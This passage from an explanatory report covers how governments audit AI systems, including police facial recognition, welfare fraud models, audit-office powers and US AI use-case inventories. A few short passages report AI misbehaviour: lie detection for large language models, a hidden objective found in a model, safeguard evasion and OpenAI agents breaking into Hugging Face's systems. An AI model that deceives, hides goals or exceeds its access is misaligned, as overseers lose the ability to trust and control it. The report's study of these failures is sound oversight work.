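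The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm and asking the police inspectorate to investigate, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office planned to try the algorithm in operations in early 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, says that forces can begin using the algorithm "from next year". The government also promised a law to make clear that such technology needs independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek injunctions against forces that break the rules.

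The main protection is that a trained operator and an investigator must both look at every match, but NPL did not test how well they do this. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators didn't know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

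NPL's figures probably make the software look more accurate than it is in real use. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so it is more likely to contain an innocent lookalike. NPL also treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass if fewer people take part in the test. An earlier NPL test, of NEC's software, produced eight false positives at medium thresholds and found no significant bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. With so few false positives, the test could have missed a large difference between groups.

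At the same hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called such tests "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Cognitec made a similar point in its defence, telling Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had greatly reduced bias. That may be true of the newer versions, but police were using version 5.5.

### How much access an audit needs

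Amnesty International had much less information when it studied Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms between 2022 and 2024. It began with desk research and drew on other organisations' published reports. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the supplier NNIT declined to give details of its contracts, citing confidentiality. NNIT builds fraud models to the specifications of ATP, the institution that administers benefit payments. This kind of research can show how a system works and whom it affects, but it can't produce a false positive rate without case outcomes.

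| System | How the auditors got access | What they had | What they could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Information requests, plus an accidental disclosure | Code, model and training data, but no outcomes | Flag rates by group |
| Amsterdam | Information request, with the city's cooperation | Code, model and totals that included outcomes | Error rates by group |
| UK police | Commission from the Home Office | Working software and photos of known people | Error rates by group and threshold |
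| Denmark | Requests to the supplier, which declined | Desk research and published reports | No error rates |

Having full access to a model did not guarantee the best measurements. The Rotterdam journalists had the whole model but couldn't calculate the false positive rate for any group. NPL needed only black-box access for its searches, submitting photos and reading the scores, but it knew the correct answer for each one. Even the Rotterdam gender test required only the list of the model's variables and a way to submit invented people to it.

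Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient, but mostly for tasks other than measuring error, such as working out why a system fails or using a model's weights to run stronger attacks that search for hidden faults. In one experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with black-box access missed.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each resource helps. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With enough computing power, going from four queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's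 internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access mattered much more for detecting cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Full access to the model's internals raised its average score to about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

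The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. An auditor with 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no such view. But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies not in the training examples. A new kind of lie could badly mislead an agency that relied on such a detector.

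These results support asking for different access for different audits, but they don't settle how much access a welfare auditor needs. The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs. The first task also measured a gap in predictions, as in Rotterdam, so the auditor didn't have to find out who had really committed fraud, which is often the most expensive part of a real audit.

Suppliers object that deeper access threatens secrecy, privacy and security. Goyal and colleagues accept that it can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that people have used even black-box access to copy models, extract training data and get around safeguards. These risks are a good reason not to give every auditor a copy of the model, but a weaker reason to refuse a supervised examination on the supplier's premises or to withhold error rates, which contain no code or personal data.

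Amsterdam's arrangement protected privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor could reduce the need for trust by watching the tests run and comparing a random sample of cases with the original files.

What outside researchers can learn and publish from on-site access also depends on its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

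The welfare agency could get most of what it needs to audit the fraud model for errors without access to the supplier's weights. It would need a contractual right to run its own cases through the system, outcomes from a random sample of recipients, and a lawful way to link those outcomes to characteristics such as nationality. It would have to arrange the random sample itself, before launch if possible, because once investigators see only the people the model selects, the agency stops learning about everyone else. Some agencies have not reached the point of negotiating access. France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

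## Inspections by audit offices and inspectors general

State auditors can demand access to government models, whereas journalists had to ask Rotterdam and Amsterdam for access to their welfare models. An audit office covers the whole government, and large US federal agencies also have an inspector general, who works inside one agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Neither works for the suppliers, and both can see records that an agency would not publish. So far, they have mostly examined how agencies manage AI systems and have seldom measured how often the systems are wrong.

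### From first request to follow-up

An audit office inspecting a welfare agency's fraud model first needs criteria, which it can take from a law, a government policy or the agency's own rules. It then asks for documents, such as the contract, the impact assessment, the test results and the minutes of the meeting where officials approved the launch. Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out. For instance, the manual may require caseworkers to question every flag, but the caseworkers may explain that they never have time. The auditors can also run technical tests if they have the skills and can get a working copy of the model.

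The agency then sees a draft and can correct mistakes, dispute conclusions and say whether it accepts each recommendation. Australian law requires the auditor to consider any comments that arrive within 28 days. After publication, the auditors check whether the agency has done what it agreed to do. They can't normally order a change or switch off the model, so they rely on parliament and publicity to put pressure on the agency.

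### GAO's criteria for AI

GAO published a framework of criteria in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework contains 31 practices in four parts. Each practice comes with questions for the agency and steps for an auditor.

| Part | Practices | Example of a question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Who is responsible for the system and for correcting it? | Organisation charts, risk plans, interviews with managers and suppliers |
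| Data | 8 | Do the data represent the people the system serves? | Samples of the training data |
| Performance | 9 | Does the system work worse for some groups? | Test plans and results, code, the model's answers to test cases |
| Monitoring | 5 | How much change over time is acceptable? | Monitoring plans, records of faults and corrections |

On governance, GAO wants supplier contracts to give enough access to data, models and parameters for an audit. Auditors should also check whether the information suppliers gave the agency is complete and accurate.

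In the data part of its guidance, GAO tells auditors to check whether samples of training data represent the population. That check could have revealed one of Rotterdam's problems, since the city's data contained far too few young people.

To assess performance, auditors examine the components separately and then the assembled system. This would suit the housing chatbot, because a good model may be working from an outdated document store. GAO also asks whether the agency has tried red-teaming.

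Monitoring largely means checking for data drift, where incoming cases no longer resemble the training data, and model drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the predictions has changed. GAO wants agencies to decide in advance how much drift they will accept, and to consider when they would retire a system. One expert at the forum pointed out that a system trained on traffic in 2019 might not be useful in 2020, because the pandemic had greatly reduced traffic.

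GAO's framework has no pass marks, and most of its steps involve collecting and reviewing documents and interviewing people. GAO also suggests analyzing training data statistically and running test cases through the model to check whether its results are accurate and reproducible. An auditor without technical staff could skip both and still complete most of the framework.

In testimony to Congress in May 2023, GAO suggested that the framework could guide the Department of Veterans Affairs. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* presented it to audit offices in other countries. In February 2024, GAO also used 11 of the framework's practices to assess a tool that the Department of Homeland Security used to find personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had fully adopted four of them and had not documented the sources of the data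 used to develop the tool.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. Its report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), presented the list and called for closer scrutiny by ministers. The consultation made the criteria harder for those organisations to dispute later, but it also let them argue for easy ones.

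The auditors then applied the list to nine algorithms in use. They looked across several policy areas for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. One sent traffic fines to the right address, and another helped decide who got housing benefit. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Because the auditors chose partly by risk, the share that failed isn't a reliable estimate for Dutch government algorithms in general.

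The police used one of the nine algorithms to forecast where and when incidents were likely, and did not check it for bias. The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

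These findings all concern control. If a police force doesn't check its system for bias, the system may or may not be biased, and someone would have to measure its errors to find out.

The auditors also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. This is a reasonable caution about rules such as M-25-21, which requires US agencies to stop using AI that doesn't comply.

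The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. Two years later, the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, of which 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The count suggests that the earlier findings had not prompted the rest of the government to check its own systems thoroughly, though it doesn't show whether the organisations fixed the six algorithms that failed.

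### The Australian tax office

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on AI at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). In May 2024 the ATO was using 43 models of its own for tasks such as assessing the risk in tax returns. None made fully automated decisions.

The auditors asked whether the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had effective arrangements for governing AI, designing and deploying its models, and monitoring the results. They examined the 14 models the ATO had deployed since July 2023, along with those it used to check claims for work-related expenses. They read records and emails, met officials, had staff walk them through systems, analysed selected models and considered contributions from citizens.

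The auditors judged the arrangements "partly effective". In August 2024, 74% of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the ATO's own framework required one. They also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 recent models. The ATO had done better with the expenses models, which it had checked for two possible biases and monitored to some extent.

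The Australian National Audit Office's audit of AI at the tax office cost about A$893,000. By June 2024, 56 government bodies had told the audit office that they had adopted AI, up from 27 a year earlier. Auditing all 56 at that price would cost about A$50 million, though many audits would probably cost less because few bodies can use AI as heavily as the tax office does. Despite the audit's cost, its published findings don't include an error rate for any model. Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh wrote that her office would keep focusing on governance while it developed the ability to do more technical audits.

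The ATO welcomed the audit and accepted all seven recommendations (ATO 2025). But its AI policy and risk guidance, planned for 2024, were already late, and it moved the date to December 2025. It expected to have a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026, nearly two years after the audit. ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a possible further audit, which would cover data and analytics more broadly.

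### A disputed fraud pilot in the US

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) is trying to recover pandemic loans that it believes were fraudulent. Smith (2026) reports in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* that by July 2026 the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud.

In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general published an advisory that compared the agency's practice with OMB's requirements. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had no final AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses. It had not convened its AI governance board, although it was already piloting several models. In May, GAO had criticised the agency's reporting on AI.

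The inspector general found that the SBA had left a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its public inventory. In January the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general considered the use high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

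The inspector general seems to have the stronger argument, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting benefit fraud, and losing a loan or coming under suspicion can ruin a small business. The managers might have argued that a flag only starts an investigation, so it isn't "a principal basis" for any decision. Settling the question would require finding out what investigators do with a flag and how often they dismiss one.

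The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general recorded them as "resolved", meaning the two sides have agreed on what to do, but they stay open until the SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out. Agreeing to create a process doesn't oblige the agency to reclassify this pilot, so the people the pilot flags may not benefit from the minimum practices.

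Other agencies have similar gaps. The US tax service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to a report from the same month described in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

### Technical tests

Inspectors general already pay for technical tests of computer security. For *FY 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the Small Business Administration's inspector general hired an accounting firm to test some of the agency's systems. The firm rated ten areas on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 counts as effective, and found progress in one. It answers to the inspector general, not to the managers whose systems it tests. The Office of Management and Budget supplies the guidance for these evaluations, but its AI memo, M-25-21, does not require an equivalent for AI.

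GAO ran technical tests on AI in 2026, when it covertly tried to get attack plans from four commercial chatbots. It needed no one's permission because the chatbots are sold to the public. It did not examine how any agency used them.

Unlike the journalists in Rotterdam, an audit office with a legal right to the case files could compare the flags from the welfare agency's fraud model with the outcomes of past investigations. It could then investigate a random sample of people the model had not flagged. This work would require statisticians and experienced fraud investigators more than AI experts.

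### The records dispute of 2026

A legal right to records is useful only if agencies respect it. In March 2025 GAO began to review the teams that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had placed in federal agencies. GAO wanted to know which computer systems the teams could use and whether they followed security rules. An AI audit depends on the same right of access and on similar evidence, such as system permissions and training records, although this review did not concern AI.

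Eighteen months later, GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reported on six agencies: the SBA, the Department of Education, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

| Agency | Information on access to systems | Information on security controls |
|---|---|---|
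| CFPB, Education, SEC | Partial | Limited |
| NOAA | Partial | No response |
| SBA, VA | No response | No response |

Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal data. GAO couldn't determine whether team members were able to view or change those data. Records on controls were also incomplete. For example, the Department of Education provided security rules signed by five of its six team members but did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth signed copy, so it is unclear whether that copy exists. GAO concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance about the safeguards, not that the safeguards had failed.

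The agencies gave several reasons for resisting the audit. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee. The CFPB complained of an "undue burden", and three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of this affected its right of access, and that it had routinely obtained and protected such information in earlier cybersecurity audits.

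NOAA's objection looks weak, because US law also allows GAO to evaluate government programmes on its own initiative. The concern about lawsuits is more understandable, since an agency may fear that its opponents in court will obtain whatever it gives GAO. That concern could justify special handling of sensitive records, but it hardly justifies not answering GAO at all.

Newhouse (2026) reports in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* that agencies had also withheld information from an earlier review, in which GAO couldn't verify whether all DOGE employees had completed required steps to avoid conflicts of interest.

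GAO had learned more at the Treasury, where it had good access. In April 2026, it reported on a DOGE team's broad access to three payment systems. It found that the Treasury bureau in charge had not fully implemented its security controls, and that a team member had failed to secure some information as a result. GAO made six recommendations but could not force the bureau to follow them. The bureau accepted three, took no position on the others and had implemented none by September.

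The SBA did not answer GAO about DOGE, but its managers discussed the fraud pilot with their own inspector general, whose advisory came out a day before GAO's report. The subject may explain the difference, since DOGE was politically much more sensitive than an overdue AI strategy. An agency may also find it harder to ignore an official who works in the same organisation.

### What an auditor can do when an agency refuses

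If an agency withholds records, the head of GAO can send it a written demand, which the agency has 20 days to answer. If the records still don't arrive, GAO can report the refusal to the president, OMB, the attorney general and Congress, and it can sue after another 20 days. The president or OMB's director can block the lawsuit for some kinds of records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. OMB writes the AI rules, so its director could in some cases prevent GAO from checking whether agencies follow them.

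GAO has rarely gone to court. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because GAO's head lacked standing to bring it. Congress confirmed in 2017 that GAO can sue for records, but a lawsuit over an AI system could easily take longer than the system stays in use.

Other auditors have different powers.

| Auditor | What it can demand | What it can do after a refusal |
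|---|---|---|
| US: GAO | Agency records | Report to the president and Congress, then sue |
| US: inspectors general | Their own agency's records; documents from companies, by subpoena | Report to the agency's head and Congress |
| Australia: Auditor-General | Information and documents from any person; entry to government premises | Seek prosecution, since refusal is an offence |
| Canada: Auditor General | Information from federal bodies; testimony under oath on accounts | Report to the House of Commons |
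| UK: Comptroller and Auditor General | Documents that the audited body holds or controls | Report to Parliament |

Australia's law is the strongest of these on paper, and it is particularly useful when an agency buys its AI, because the auditor can go directly to the supplier. In the UK, the auditor's right of access covers documents in the audited body's custody or control. If the welfare agency's contract doesn't entitle it to the supplier's test results, the auditor may not be able to get them either. Canada's auditor has broad rights but cannot rely on the courts to enforce them. In 1989 the Supreme Court refused to order the government to hand over cabinet records about an oil company purchase, and held that the auditor's proper remedy was to report the matter to the House of Commons.

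US inspectors general can also obtain records from suppliers. If the Small Business Administration (SBA) withheld records about its fraud pilot, its inspector general could subpoena the records of its supplier, Palantir. But inspectors general have less secure jobs. President Trump dismissed the SBA's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Some options don't require the agency's cooperation. A congressional committee can issue its own subpoena, but the minority party usually can't do this alone, and the Democrats who asked for the DOGE review were in the minority. An auditor can also test a public chatbot from outside, as GAO did. This would work for the housing chatbot but not for the fraud model, which only the agency's staff can use.

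An auditor can also put the burden of proof on the agency. M-25-21 requires agencies to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use. If an agency can't or won't produce a test report, the auditor can record that the agency has not shown compliance, without proving that the test never took place. But this works only for high-impact uses, and the agency makes the initial decision about which uses qualify.

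## What agencies report about their own compliance

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses, called a use case inventory. For high-impact uses in full operation, they must also state whether they have carried out the minimum practices. The inventories cover nearly all of the civilian government, but agencies write the entries themselves, and audit offices and inspectors general have looked closely at only a few agencies.

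### What goes into the US inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) gave agencies until 28 January 2026 to post their lists of AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most research. Twenty common office uses, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, go on a separate, shorter list. Agencies may withhold an entry if the law or government policy justifies it, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a mistake.

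OMB asks agencies nine questions about the minimum practices, most of them multiple choice. Topics include whether the agency tested the system before deployment, whether anyone reviewed it independently, and whether people can appeal. OMB doesn't ask for the test results, so a "yes" on testing doesn't show how well the system did.

### 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact

For 2025, 41 agencies listed 3,611 AI uses and labelled 445 of them (12%) high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's combined file, counts 1,040 fully deployed uses (29%), 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still being developed or bought, and 314 retired uses. The rest have no stated stage.

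Published growth rates for federal agencies' reported AI uses range from about 70% to 105%, depending on the 2024 baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* starts from 1,757 uses, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) starts from about 2,133. The lower baseline seems to be an early count, because MeriTalk reported about 1,700 uses from 37 agencies when the 2024 inventory came out. The higher baseline covers 41 agencies.

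Even the lower growth rate probably exaggerates how much more AI the government is using. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research and development projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

Three departments account for 384 of the 445 high-impact uses: Veterans Affairs (VA) with 215, Justice with 114 and Homeland Security (DHS) with 55. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 447 uses, more than any other agency, but labelled only two of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 89 health and medical uses at HHS and 166 at VA. Part of the difference is that VA runs a large hospital system, but the two departments probably also interpret the definition differently. An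 agency that labels few uses high-impact has few questions to answer, so it can look more compliant than one that applies the label more broadly.

### Reading the blanks

The table gives AI Analytics' counts for five of the practices, out of 445 high-impact uses.

| Practice | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
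| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures count uses of AI rather than agencies, although AI Analytics introduces them by saying that about seven in ten agencies are silent. An agency may have tested a system and left the answer blank, so the share of high-impact uses with completed testing could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 318 uses with a blank had been tested, to 82%, if all of them had. Agencies reported completed testing for 35% of the 127 uses with an answer about testing, and an appeals process for only 16 of the 128 with an answer about appeals.

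AI Analytics doesn't split the blanks by agency, but most of them are probably VA's. In April 2026, VA posted a new version of its inventory that added sections on the minimum practices and filled them in for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA said it complied with OMB's requirements. If so, it had tested at least 90 systems. The table shows only 45, so all 215 of VA's high-impact uses were probably blank in OMB's file. They would account for about two thirds of the blanks. Other agencies would have left 103 of their 230 uses blank, or 45%.

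VA broke no rule by leaving many of the answers blank. It had about 94 uses in operation before it moved four out of deployment around the deadline, and it didn't have to answer the questions for the other 121 or so.

Brookings avoids this problem by counting only deployed uses, and finds that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some required information. This is better evidence that agencies broke the reporting rules, though a use counts even if only one answer is missing. The figure can't include VA's new answers, because with 90 complete entries the share could be no higher than 80%, even if agencies had deployed all 445 high-impact uses. It therefore describes reporting before the deadline and overstates how much was missing afterwards.

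The label "pre-deployment" isn't always reliable. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, applied it to a translation tool for immigration interviews. In July, ICE changed the tool's status to deployed, with a start date of June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Because of the wrong label, ICE had not had to answer questions about a high-impact tool that was already in use.

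### The deadline of 3 April 2026

By 3 April agencies had to put the minimum practices in place for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table compares some of their answers with the inventories they posted.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory contained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal data |
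| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress, independent review not completed |
| VA | It complied | Answers for 90 deployed uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still checking its uses | One use no longer high-impact; requirements unfinished for the one deployed high-impact use |
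| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses no longer high-impact |

NASA's answer doesn't match its own inventory, since OMB requires both independent review and monitoring. Labor's statement would be true even if all its uses had met the standard, so it doesn't show that the department stopped any of them. VA's changes are better evidence that the deadline had an effect, because VA took four uses out of operation and added answers to 90 entries. Those answers could still describe testing that VA had done long before.

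Five departments neither replied nor posted an update: Justice, DHS, HHS, Commerce and Transportation. Justice and DHS together had 169 high-impact uses, 38% of the total. FedScoop reported in January that the FBI, part of Justice, had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which could explain some delay. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Without updates, the public couldn't check whether these departments had stopped using any non-compliant AI, though a missing update doesn't prove that a department ignored the rules.

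Readers could not tell from some inventories whether the deadline applied. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, posted its inventory late and without risk levels. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general later disagreed about a fraud pilot the agency had left off its inventory, according to Bracken.

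### Why there were so few waivers

OMB told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April. If a use is too sensitive to list, the agency must still publish how many practices it has waived. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. Its one example came from the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

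Agencies had used a different exemption heavily under the Biden administration's rules. At its release, the 2024 inventory listed 227 uses that agencies considered a risk to rights or safety, and 206 of these had extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk. Independent evaluation and impact assessments were among the requirements agencies most often wanted to postpone.

The small number of waivers in 2026 probably doesn't mean that the government as a whole had caught up, given the many blanks and late updates. Agencies also had easier options than a waiver, which the chief AI officer must report to OMB and recertify every year. They could decide that a use wasn't high-impact, call it a pilot or leave the answers blank.

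Agencies also differ in how they decide on waivers. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) compares four agencies' compliance plans, most from autumn 2025. The General Services Administration sends requests to a board of senior officials as well as the chief AI officer. The Labor Department expected no waivers and had no set process for them. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. also expected none, but was still writing its procedure. Langevin worries that protection will depend more on an agency's staff and money than on the risks of its AI.

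A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gave the department's chief AI officer much broader power, including the ability to waive any of the department's own AI requirements and bans, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. One of the bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Also in September 2026, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people.

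Any waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS still has to report waivers of the minimum practices to OMB. But OMB's reporting rule covers only those practices, so if the chief AI officer waived the department's own ban on monitoring, people outside the department might not find out. Tom Bowman of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the directive requires no notice to Congress or the public, no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and no expiry date.

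### Moving uses out of the high-impact category

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, including 207 of the 351 that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024. Agencies kept 175 of those 207 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They also labelled eight other uses high-impact for the first time. The true number of downgrades may well be higher, because Brookings could not match the other 144 flagged uses. Some may have new names, and agencies may have retired or dropped the rest.

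In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI's output wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's wording is "a principal basis", which is easier to meet, since a decision can have several. An agency that asks whether the AI is the main reason for a decision will exempt too many uses.

Some downgrades seem reasonable. The Energy Department's two were for versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The case for downgrading tools that sort threats for FBI field offices is weaker. If agents work down a ranked list and never reach the bottom, the software's ranking in effect determines which threats they ignore, even though a human decides what to do about every threat they read.

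Another 110 uses fall into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies determined they were not. One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people's addresses. DHS argued that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and aren't a principal basis for any decision, FedScoop reported in January. Officers check each lead before they act, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

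*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this kind of defence a fallacy. Officers reviewing the tool's output can correct some mistakes, such as an out-of-date address, but the tool still affects which addresses they consider. DHS could test its claim by recording how often officers reject a lead and how often they visit addresses the tool didn't suggest.

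Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. A test based on that question would be harder to evade, but it would cover many minor tools, such as a search engine that a caseworker uses to look up a rule. OMB would probably have to set lighter requirements for those tools.

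The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) concluded in an August 2026 memo that AI used to evaluate applicants, write job announcements, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop, OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review becomes the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was covered.

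This condition is stricter than requiring a human to sign off, and a recruiter who met it would be a real safeguard. But agencies buy such tools to save time. A recruiter who reads, say, all 500 applications for a job closely enough to judge the AI's summaries saves little work, and one who reads only the summaries doesn't meet OPM's condition. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but said that an AI recommendation about a candidate will logically have a large influence on who gets the job. He added that the high-impact label requires safeguards but doesn't ban a tool, as OPM's memo also states.

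ICE interpreted the rules more cautiously and labelled its own AI tool for screening résumés high-impact. It retired the tool within months of first using it in January 2026.

### Homeland Security's July update

DHS filled in most of its missing answers in July, more than three months after the deadline. It is unclear whether the department had carried out the practices by 3 April or had kept using some of the tools without them.

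FedScoop found that other entries had lost information. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, decided that an app travellers use to verify their identity was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted its answers about the reader's safeguards, all of which had been "in progress", and didn't explain in the entry why the reader qualified for the pilot exemption.

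The department did better with two other systems. It explained why it had downgraded a database of visa applicants, which it described as an advanced search function. It also upgraded Answer Engine, an airport screening tool, to high-impact and described its safeguards. But it answered that an appeal process for the tool was "not applicable", which Bowman questioned because a wrong result could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

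ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. Given the timing, the new rules may have contributed, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't been useful.

### How accurate the inventories are

Outside checks have found mistakes in the inventories for years. In December 2023, GAO reported that only five of the 20 agencies that used AI had given complete information on every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as not giving a use's stage of development, and two had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. In 2024, GAO recommended that DHS start checking the accuracy of its entries.

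GAO's March 2026 report on the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows how much outsiders can miss. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses on its internal list. It considered 65 of them either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could expect to see fewer than half. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency, and several contractor-supplied tools for building criminal cases weren't on the list at all. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but didn't add it to the internal list until June 2025. GAO could find these problems because it had the internal list and interviewed officials. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

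The FBI's figures differ too. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory listed 50 FBI uses of AI, but in August 2026 the bureau's top AI official said it had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Some of the difference may be recent growth, and the FBI may have lawfully withheld other uses from the inventory.

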